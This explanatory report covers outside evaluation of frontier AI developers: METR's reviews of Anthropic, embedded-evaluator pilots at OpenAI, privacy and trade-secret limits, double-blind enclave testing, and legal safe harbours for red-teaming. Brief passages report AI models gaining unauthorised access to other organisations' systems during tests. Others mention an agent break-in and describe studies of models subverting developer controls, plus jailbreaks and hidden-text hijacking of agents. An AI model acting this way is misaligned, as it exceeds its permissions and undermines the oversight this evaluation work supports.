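METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments, which can show whether non-public evidence leads an outsider to a different view. In October 2026, three METR researchers examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. They read the internal version of the company's risk report but had no wider access to its staff or systems (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

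The outside evaluators' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models' abilities were limited. They gave little credit to the company's safeguards or alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

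A reader of the public version would therefore have overestimated Anthropic's monitoring. This is some of the clearest evidence that deeper access can change an evaluator's conclusion, and the access was a fuller document, which would be easy to provide. Such reviews are still limited because the public can't inspect the examples and has to trust METR's reading of them. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR reported that the company's comments did not change METR's conclusions.

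In a second project, METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They worked nearly 140 days in total, compared with at most 18 on site at OpenAI.

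METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. An internal research team might reasonably ask the same question and be as uncertain about the answer.

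Anthropic let METR publish its highest-level conclusions about risk but redacted from the published report a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that it had relied on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are.

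The access also let METR question one of Anthropic's judgements about itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Someone who had not seen the private evidence drew a stronger conclusion than METR did. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, defined as progress at twice the fastest sustained earlier rate, plausibly because of AI. The company had told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued from the public report that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. Cotra works at METR and was one of the three investigators at OpenAI,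 but did not take part in the Anthropic study or see the unredacted version. METR's range extends from well below double to well above it, so other readers could disagree with Cotra, and the redacted evidence might settle the question.

Preparing for METR's review also led Anthropic to discover a gap in its internal search for incidents. In July the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, although METR had no power to order this, and found no others of similar severity.

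### The September offers and the experts' conditions

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which evaluates whether AI models scheme against their developers, adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as well as its model. For example, an evaluator may need to know whether the company monitors every internal use of its model.

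On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered to let outside evaluators work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish. Amodei had called on the industry to slow AI development, and wanted outsiders to be able to check that companies were doing so. Anthropic would be able to redact sensitive material, but could not redact findings just because they were unfavourable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise the same day.

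Less than a week later, more than 100 researchers and other experts responded with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as Casper and Brundage, whose research on audit access is directly relevant to the offers. They welcomed the idea but asked for firm conditions on independence, publication and access. The forum is a coalition of evaluation organisations that includes METR, so some signatories were setting terms for work they hoped to do themselves.

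Other specialists doubted that evaluators could stay independent. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, said in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors who share desks and Friday drinks with employees come to see them as friends. The lawyer Lilian Edwards called the plan a "recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo also insisted that auditors need access to people above all, because even a million documents are useless if nobody can explain them. The conversations that inform evaluators may therefore also make them sympathetic to the company.

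Anthropic moved first, announcing a partnership with the consultancy Accenture on 18 September. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying Accenture but says pooled or government funding would be better.

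In October Anthropic also began giving METR "employee-like access". Anthropic was working with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and discussing a role for Hugging Face, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees now have desks and company equipment in Anthropic's offices and access to internal tools, though the company can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR's study of Anthropic's research speed overlapped with this arrangement for only two weeks, so its results are weak evidence of what the new access will allow.

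OpenAI published principles for outside assessors on 22 September. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one principle was to give the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

### OpenAI's pilots fall short of employee-level access

On 16 November OpenAI announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has published the terms of its six-week pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce staff will review OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. The table compares the pilot's terms with the conditions in the experts' letter.

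| What the experts asked for | What Transluce's agreement provides |
|---|---|
| Independent evaluators with full editorial control | No payment, and Transluce controls its report; OpenAI must approve the staff who take part |
| Several evaluators with different expertise | Three other organisations have pilots of their own |
| Publication of findings and evidence, with narrow and time-limited redactions | OpenAI can request redaction of intellectual property and other non-public information; no public results on internal-only models |
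| Direct communication with the company's board | A complete report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
| Protection from retaliation | No specific protection listed; Transluce can take disputes to the same committee |
| Access equal to that of senior staff doing similar work | Selected models, tests, transcripts and safety documents; OpenAI decides on further requests |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The rule on internal-only models matters most because outsiders can't test those models any other way. Transluce may study such a model and report a serious fault to the board's committee, but it can't publish the result. It can disclose which access requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

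Apollo Research's pilot is larger, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team will examine whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI would notice if a model did. OpenAI is to provide unreleased models, versions saved during training, training data and the computing power for independent tests.

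Talking to staff is more restricted. Apollo can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and must involve the company before a substantive conversation with anyone else. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo can't publish what it learns from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend. Apollo could look for evidence in the logs, but if the logs were incomplete, it would need OpenAI's confirmation before it could publish the claim.

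This rule could prevent Apollo from publishing mistaken gossip, but it could also discourage employees from raising concerns at a company that had dismissed three safety researchers the month before. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other staff, that this work had no standards yet, and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Both views appear in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

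In one of the other two pilots, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests missed, and will set its own priorities within that run. In the other, Goodfire studies models' internal activity, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's role to contract work, and concludes that the programme as a whole is welcome but does not fulfil Altman's promise.

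### Deeper access for a few or wider access for many

Evaluators can answer some questions only from inside a company. METR could not have judged Anthropic's monitoring from the public report, and nobody could have learned why the agents acted as they did in the Hugging Face break-in without OpenAI's records. With enough time, outsiders have done work much like an internal team's, and they have sometimes reached less favorable conclusions than the company did. These cases don't show whether outsiders find as much as employees do, because no company has given the same problem to both and compared the results.

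The companies also let in only a few outside evaluators, whom they chose themselves. METR has worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a blind spot in its methods could affect what the public learns about both. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that many of the forum's twelve member organisations share funders and former colleagues with the AI industry. Bak-Coleman's follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, adds that the forum's standard for independence cannot stop an evaluator from softening a report in the hope of being invited back. The terms METR accepted in early 2026 suggest this pressure is real, although its later criticism of Anthropic shows that an evaluator can resist it.

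Refusing payment does not remove the pressure on evaluators, because their work still depends on access. Having several evaluators would help more if they disagreed in public, as the experts' letter proposes. Readers could then compare two interpretations of the same evidence, even though they cannot see it themselves. Rotating evaluators might also reduce the influence of friendships, but newcomers would need training on the company's systems.

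Wider access has different strengths. Many researchers can repeat a test on a released model and catch one another's mistakes, but nobody outside Anthropic can repeat METR's interviews there. Independent researchers also choose questions that neither the company nor its evaluators have thought of. The embedded evaluators have announced work on the dangers, alignment and safeguards of frontier models, but none on whether hiring or welfare tools built on those models treat people fairly. The companies that use such tools have made no comparable offer.

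The experts' letter and Transluce both describe embedded evaluation as a complement to broader access for independent researchers. A company could reserve unreleased models and staff interviews for a few evaluators while giving many more researchers generous query access to its released models. But it might host a few evaluators and then consider its duty to everyone else fulfilled. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that even embedded evaluations may achieve little if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions.

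## Trade secrets, security and privacy as reasons to refuse access

Companies that have admitted embedded evaluators chose only a few, and most other outsiders get far less access. Companies usually defend these limits by arguing that wider access would expose trade secrets, let someone steal or copy a model, disclose personal data, spread dangerous abilities, or take too much staff time and computing power. All of these harms are possible, but their likelihood depends heavily on the kind of access. Letting a researcher query a hiring tool is much less risky than giving them a frontier model's weights.

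### Trade secrets

A trade secret is valuable only while competitors don't know it. If a secret training method leaks to rivals, the company can sue whoever leaked it, but the rivals will still know the method. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several AI companies could carry know-how from one to another without meaning to, and METR has already worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI.

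Documents and staff interviews carry most of the risk of exposing trade secrets, because they can show what a company tried and why it worked. Model access can reveal secrets too. Charnock and colleagues cite research that used a model's word probabilities to work out hidden details of its architecture. A language model calculates a score for every word in its vocabulary from a much shorter list of internal numbers, and someone who collects enough sets of scores can calculate how long that list is. The length of the list is a design choice, but a rival could not rebuild the model from it.

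There is little evidence of auditors leaking AI secrets. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) notes that the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, but that case involved an employee, not an auditor. However, very few auditors have had deep access to frontier models, so the lack of known leaks is weak evidence that such access is safe.

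Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers, who attack a company's systems to find security holes. They suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Trade secrecy is also a weak reason to withhold records of outcomes, since an employer's list of accepted and rejected applicants, for example, reveals little about how its software works.

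### Stolen weights and copied answers

Anyone who obtains a frontier model's weights can run the model without paying to train it, fine-tune away its safeguards and pass on copies that the developer can never recall. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) lists model theft among the dangers of remote evaluation. The risk is greatest when the weights leave the developer's control, but auditors can do much of their work while the developer keeps them.

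A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights. In distillation, developers collect a strong model's answers and train another model to imitate them. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a small academic example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and produced 10,750 examples to further train an Alibaba model.

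In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, all Chinese companies, of distilling US models on an industrial scale. According to the agencies, the companies had extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The agencies said they did this through APIs, cloud services, shared premium subscriptions and unofficial resellers known as "transfer stations", which helped them get around regional restrictions.

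The companies had only black-box access through all these routes. Limiting auditors to queries therefore doesn't remove the risk of copying, and refusing auditors the weights would not have stopped these campaigns.

Sources disagree about how important distillation is. The agencies call it the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, but two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. According to AsiaOne, distillation is legal and cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities. Still, there is much stronger evidence that customers copy models than that auditors leak secrets.

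An audit usually needs far fewer queries than a large copying campaign. Anthropic has said that Chinese labs generated 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google has described an attack involving 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare. Goyal and colleagues' lie-detection audits used at most 3,000 transcripts per model. But the accounts Anthropic described averaged only about 670 exchanges each, so a company that checks accounts one at a time can't use volume to tell an auditor from a copier.

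The risk that an auditor's access will help a rival copy a model depends largely on what the auditor asks for. Thousands of "accept" or "reject" decisions on CVs would do little to improve a rival's general-purpose model, while the same number of worked solutions to hard problems could improve it a lot. A model's written reasoning is especially useful for copying, and the agencies list extracting it among the advanced tactics. Evaluators looking for deception want that same reasoning, so a company's concern about their requests is reasonable.

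Defences against copying can also distort an audit. The agencies advise companies to look for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage, and to subtly alter the answers they give suspected copiers. An auditor who uses ordinary customer accounts to avoid special treatment could trigger both measures and then report faults that real customers never encounter. Registering an account with the company as an auditor would avoid this problem but reveal which queries were tests. The auditor could instead send similar questions through both kinds of account and compare the answers.

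### Personal data

People who apply for a job or a benefit do not expect a researcher to read their files, and nobody can undo a leak of their medical or financial history. Removing names may not be enough to protect them. If a town has only one blind applicant aged 58, a neighbour could recognise that person's record.

Organisations sometimes release personal data by mistake, as Rotterdam did when it gave welfare records to journalists. Queries can also expose personal data, because a language model may memorise passages from its training data and repeat them. Goyal and colleagues cite researchers who extracted training data using only an API.

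The risk is highest when researchers receive training data, logs or records of individual outcomes, and low when they test a hiring tool with invented CVs. Companies already let some of their own staff analyse real records, so they could apply the same controls to outsiders. Each additional person with access still adds some risk, which is a good reason to give researchers only the fields they need. For a study of discrimination, those will include fields such as race or disability.

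### Dangerous abilities

A frontier model without its safeguards may help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon. Charnock and colleagues imagine a malicious evaluator who uses such a model for hacking. They add that an evaluator who can fine-tune a model and examine its safety filters learns how to defeat those filters, and that this knowledge would help attackers if it leaked.

The risk of a malicious evaluator is a strong argument against giving unrestricted access to many people, although Charnock and colleagues present it as a possibility, not as something that has happened. The argument applies mainly to model versions with fewer safeguards, to fine-tuning, and to detailed reports of successful attacks. Companies can screen evaluators, give them accounts that expire, and record what they do. But those records would also show the company the evaluators' test questions, which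 may need to stay secret.

The security argument hardly applies to a CV-ranking program, which can't help anyone build a weapon. The closest concern for such systems is that people could learn to cheat them. Sweden's Social Insurance Agency gave this reason for keeping details of its fraud-detection model secret.

### Staff time and computing power

Outside evaluations take up the time of hard-to-replace engineers, who have to set up secure access, explain results and supervise visitors. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have few people with the right experience and that a long evaluation could interfere with a release. Computing power can also be expensive, as the AI-assisted investigation of the Hugging Face break-in showed.

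Spending less time negotiating would help, and Charnock and colleagues recommend common standards and a single member of staff to coordinate each evaluation. Evaluators can also start earlier. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, Apollo Research has proposed examining models during training, which need not delay a release.

The largest developers can probably afford this work, given that Anthropic expects to invest at least $1 billion in outside evaluation. The objection is more convincing when it comes from a small software company that receives dozens of requests for documents and interviews. Queries cost much less than either. If each query to a hiring tool cost one cent, an audit with 10,000 queries for each of two groups would cost $200, which the researcher could pay.

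### Reading rooms

An on-site reading room suits documents that a company won't send to anyone. Staff check the auditor's identity, provide a company computer that holds only the agreed files, and may escort the auditor around the building. They record which files the auditor opens. The company may inspect or forbid notes, and nothing leaves without its approval. Charnock and colleagues note that other industries routinely use such rooms.

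Auditors can judge a policy or follow a decision through a file this way, but they usually can't run their own software or check a passage again after they leave. Comparing 5,000 incident reports by hand would be very slow. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share directly. The auditor would depend on those summaries, which can be misleading, as one was in the investigation at OpenAI.

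### Remote secure environments

A remote secure environment is better suited to large datasets. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, regulators can require one for sensitive data. The company or an independent operator runs it, and the researcher can analyse the records but not download them. To take out a table or chart, the researcher submits it to a reviewer, who releases it only if it doesn't identify anyone. The reviewer might reject a table with a category of only two people, for example.

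This arrangement supports most ordinary statistical work, including measuring error rates for different groups. But researchers can't link the records to their own data unless the operator agrees to import it. Reviewers may also block results about small groups, and other scientists can't repeat the analysis unless they get access too. If the company is the operator, it can see which questions the researcher is pursuing before publication.

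### Interfaces that run a researcher's code

With this method, the researcher can study the data or the weights without seeing them. The company publishes a description of them or a set of fake records in the same format, and the researcher writes code against those and submits it. The company checks that the code won't reveal anything confidential, runs it on the real material and returns the results. Amsterdam's staff did a simple version of this for journalists.

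The same approach works for models. An interface can let evaluators do much of what white-box access allows without releasing the weights, by returning a model's internal activity or fine-tuning the model on the evaluators' data. MINT Research describes a more limited proposal from Apollo, in which evaluators would send questions for a developer to run on versions of a model saved during training.

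Researchers who can't browse the material may miss anything they weren't already looking for. In Rotterdam, the journalists noticed the unexplained "0" entries for language because they had the records. Researchers who could only submit code might have unknowingly counted those people as a separate language group. Following up a surprising result can also take days if the company has to approve each new piece of code. Unless researchers can check, they have to trust that the company ran their code on the right model or data.

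### Privacy-protecting statistics

Even totals can reveal information about individuals. If an office reports 41 rejected applicants on Monday and 42 on Tuesday, anyone who knows that only Ana applied in between can tell that the office rejected her. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each published result. *Hashmarks*, a proposal for confidential AI tests, describes the aim as protecting individuals while still allowing useful findings.

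The method limits how much any one person's record can change the probability of a result:

Pr(result with Ana's record) ≤ e^ε × Pr(result without Ana's record)

The same limit applies with the two sides swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more protection. With ε = 0.1, including Ana's record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5 per cent, so readers can learn very little about Ana from the published figure.

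Stronger protection requires more noise. For a simple count, a standard form of the method adds noise that stays within about 3/ε of zero 95 per cent of the time, or within about 30 people when ε = 0.1. If a welfare system wrongly flagged 2,500 of 5,000 women, the published count would usually fall between 2,470 and 2,530, which is accurate enough for most purposes. But if it wrongly flagged 25 of 50 blind applicants, the count could be anywhere from −5 to 55, which would be useless.

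Differential privacy works well for large groups and badly for the small ones that researchers often most need to study. It also limits how many questions they can ask, because the values of ε, which measure privacy loss, add up across questions. Ten questions at 0.1 use a total of 1, and once researchers reach the limit set by the data holder, they can't follow up an unexpected finding. The method doesn't help an auditor who needs to know why a system rejected a particular person.

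### Why auditors keep their questions secret

Auditors also have reason to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train its model to pass the test. A model can also be trained on the questions by accident, when questions stored in a log end up in later training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models, and another study in which scores were more inflated when there was more leakage and when the model was larger.

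Even a small leak of test questions can raise a model's score. Suppose a model gives safe answers to 70 per cent of dangerous questions it hasn't seen, and training has taught it safe answers to 200 of the 1,000 questions in a test. It would score 100 per cent on those 200 and 70 per cent on the other 800, or 76 per cent overall. The score alone wouldn't show that the improvement came from the leaked questions.

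Some test questions are also dangerous in themselves. A government test of whether a model can help make biological weapons may contain information that officials don't want to give a private company. An evaluator who tests a model through the developer's API sends the developer every question in readable form. The developer can promise not to keep the questions, but the evaluator has to trust that promise.

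### The double-blind test by AVERI and Google

In August 2026 Google DeepMind and several partners announced a test designed to protect both the developer's and the evaluator's secrets. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), led by Miles Brundage, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small, inexpensive Google model, on unused questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. The questions covered dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions.

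| | AVERI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Could see them | Could not see them |
| Model's answers | Could see and grade them | Could not see them |
| Model's weights | Could not see them | Could see them |
| Code that ran the model | Could not inspect all of it | Could see it |
| Findings | Wrote the report | Received the report in confidence |

The test ran in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory. The chip creates the encryption key when the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops, so even the owner of the computer should be unable to read the contents. Each side also needed proof that the enclave was running the agreed software before it sent its secrets. Hardware attestation provides that proof. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure, which works like this:

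1. One party starts the enclave on a rented machine. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special control over it.
2. As each layer of software loads, the machine records its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.
3. The chip signs a report of these hashes with a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer built into it. The manufacturer publishes a certificate showing that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
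4. Each party checks the signature and compares the hashes with the ones it expects. The report must include a new number supplied by that party, so nobody can reuse an old report.
5. If everything matches, the developer sends the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends the encrypted questions.
6. Each party approves the code before it runs. A party can hide parts of its own code, but software checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
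7. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever the parties agreed should receive them.

The pilot did not fully meet this design. Google's model relied on proprietary code, and the team decided that replacing it with open-source components would take too much engineering work. AVERI therefore could not inspect all the code that handled its questions, and the approved-list check did not cover everything. AVERI knew it might miss a way for the uninspected code to send questions out, and accepted this gap.

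The operating system was also only partly verifiable. Its source code is open and Google publishes the expected hashes, but outsiders can't build an identical copy to compare because each build uses private signing keys. AVERI confirmed from a matching hash that the enclave was running the version Google had published, but could not independently confirm that this version came from the public source code.

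Google's services signed and verified the attestation report, so AVERI relied on Google to help confirm that Google could not see the questions. Enclaves normally protect a customer from a cloud provider, on the assumption that the provider and the chip's manufacturer won't work together against the customer. In this test, Google was the cloud provider, the model's owner and the company AVERI wanted to keep the questions from. An independent cloud provider and verification service would have strengthened the separation.

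Google DeepMind's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), states that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts." There is no sign that Google did see them, but the statement depends partly on code and checks that Google controlled. The pilot was still a real advance on sending questions through an ordinary API. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that an earlier trial, run in 2024 by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, used only public material, namely the old model GPT-2 and a set of biology questions.

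An evaluator also needs to know that the model in the enclave is the one customers use. A company could load a safer version for the test, and attestation of the software alone would not reveal the switch. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, proposes a system that would let users verify that the model they are using has passed an audit. Until companies offer something similar, evaluators would have to compare the enclave's answers with the public service's, using questions they don't need to keep secret.

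AVERI had black-box access in the pilot, meaning it sent questions and graded the answers. In principle, an enclave could also run approved code that analyzes a model's internal activity, so the method could support deeper audits. According to MINT Research, AVERI took no payment and nobody published a safety score for Gemini. The pilot therefore showed the public how the method works without revealing how Gemini performed.

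Trask and colleagues estimate that encryption adds less than 5 per cent to the computing required, citing measurements by the chipmaker NVIDIA. Legal agreements and code review took more effort, and both sides would have to repeat much of that work for each new test unless they agreed on standard terms. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single graphics chip, but the largest frontier models need many chips working together, so the next step is to build enclaves that span clusters of machines.

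## Legal risk, freedom to publish and influence over decisions

Reading rooms and secure enclaves can let outside researchers examine much of the same material as employees, but outsiders may still lose their accounts or face lawsuits if they attack a company's chatbot to find its faults, which employees can do as part of their job. Outsiders may be freer to publish the results, while employees are usually better placed to get the faults fixed.

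### Safety tests can break a company's terms

AI companies generally forbid customers from making a model produce dangerous or offensive material. Safety researchers have to try this to learn whether the safeguards work. A researcher who asks a chatbot for bomb-making instructions may look the same to the company as someone who wants to build a bomb.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared the policies of seven developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. The companies' terms allowed them to close researchers' accounts or take legal action. The study found any sign of a process for appealing against a suspension at only three of the seven.

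The researchers knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the people concerned, so readers can't judge how often the companies had good reason. They do describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist and one of the paper's authors, who showed that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account Southen used, without warning or explanation. A suspension can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars in lost fees, and bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open another account.

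Fear of a ban can also lead some researchers to choose milder subjects, such as text instead of disturbing images, and others to show their findings only to close contacts. Researchers may also worry about their chances of a job at the company, according to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk on the proposal. The paper's evidence for these effects comes from informal discussions among people who had chosen to do safety research, so it leaves out anyone the risk deterred entirely. Longpre and colleagues also describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax, so uncertainty may have deterred more research than the bans themselves.

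### Computer-misuse and copyright law

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation or exceeds the access it allowed. How the Act applies to hostile prompts is a complicated legal question. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

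The Justice Department announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. That policy does not stop a company from suing, and it may not cover research on bias or harmful answers. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* quotes Ilona Cohen as saying the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Cohen is the chief legal officer of HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders for finding security flaws.

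Copyright law adds a second risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the government can grant exemptions, and in the 2024 round researchers asked for one to cover tests of whether AI systems are trustworthy. NTIA, a US telecommunications agency, supported the request. The government refused it, following the recommendation in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024).

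The Office refused mainly because it thought the researchers' usual methods did not break section 1201 in the first place:

- Researchers who open a new account after a ban still log in with valid details, so they do not bypass the login system.
- Those who slow down their queries to stay within a usage limit are complying with the limit.
- A jailbreak prompt, which tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards, appears to go through the same processing as any other prompt.

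The Copyright Office concluded that the real obstacle was the company's control of its own service, which a copyright exemption would not change. It added that it was not approving the researchers' conduct. One of its officials said the refusal to grant the exemption was not a judgement on the policy behind the research, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

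The Hacking Policy Council, which had campaigned for the exemption, welcomed this reasoning. If a company threatens a researcher under section 1201 for using these methods, the researcher can now cite the Office's view, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains. But other techniques, such as breaking encryption, could still be illegal, and the Office's view does not protect researchers from liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

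Petitions for the next round closed in August 2026, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). A new request would also fail under the 2024 reasoning unless petitioners can show that section 1201 itself blocks their work.

Suppose a researcher opens three accounts in the names of invented employers and submits 20,000 fictional CVs to a hiring tool. Under the Copyright Office's reasoning, this probably does not violate section 1201. The vendor could still close the accounts for breach of its terms or sue the researcher for exceeding the access it allowed. The vendor's own staff could submit the same CVs without either risk.

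### Two kinds of safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues propose a safe harbour for good-faith research, with a legal part and a technical part. Under the legal part, a company would treat the research as authorised, waive the terms that forbid it and not sue under computer-misuse or copyright law. If somebody else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was in good faith.

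The technical part protects researchers' accounts, because a promise not to sue is of little use to someone who can no longer log in. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith research. It would also explain how researchers can appeal, and it would restore any account it had wrongly suspended. It could let universities or non-profits decide which researchers' accounts to approve.

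In return, researchers would report faults promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would not disrupt the service or deliberately use other people's data.

How well a safe harbour protects researchers depends largely on who decides what counts as good faith. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic both had safe harbours for security research that left this decision to the company. Under the proposal, researchers could defend their conduct in court. Longpre and colleagues say protection would depend on what people did, so criminals could not get it just by claiming to be researchers, as companies might fear. Someone who used a jailbreak to commit fraud would still be liable.

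That answer works better for lawsuits than for account bans. A court can examine someone's conduct a year later, but a company that sees a user asking how to make a pathogen has to decide at once whether to ban the account. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and suggest reviewing some projects in advance. Their safe harbour also could not protect anyone from prosecution. Generating certain images is a crime in some places, even as a test, and only the government can reliably protect researchers from being charged.

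### What companies and lawmakers have adopted

After reading an early draft of the paper, and before it was published, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, although the scope remained unclear. Even so, none of the seven developers offered comprehensive protection, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*.

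In January 2026, HackerOne published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). It includes the main legal promises in Longpre and colleagues' proposal, but the announcement named no adopters. The safe harbour covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. A recruitment firm that adopted it for a hiring tool built on another company's model could authorise tests of the tool, but could not stop the model's developer from closing the firm's account.

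Some companies also pay for reports of faults. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public safety programme that rewards people for showing, for example, that hidden text on a website can hijack its AI agents. That attack has to work at least half the time, so the programme would not reward a rare but serious failure. It also excludes most jailbreaks. The launch announcement contains no promise of legal protection, so researchers would have to rely on OpenAI's other policies.

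*A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) pointed out that Congress encouraged companies to protect security researchers but not those who study AI safety. In the EU, companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow its rules.

### Who controls what outsiders publish

An independent researcher with an ordinary account can usually publish without asking permission, but risks losing the account. Researchers who want more access or legal protection often have to accept limits on publication. For instance, Anthropic's policy on reporting security flaws asks researchers to give notice before disclosing a flaw. The company told researchers that it supported their right to publish and wanted only to coordinate the timing.

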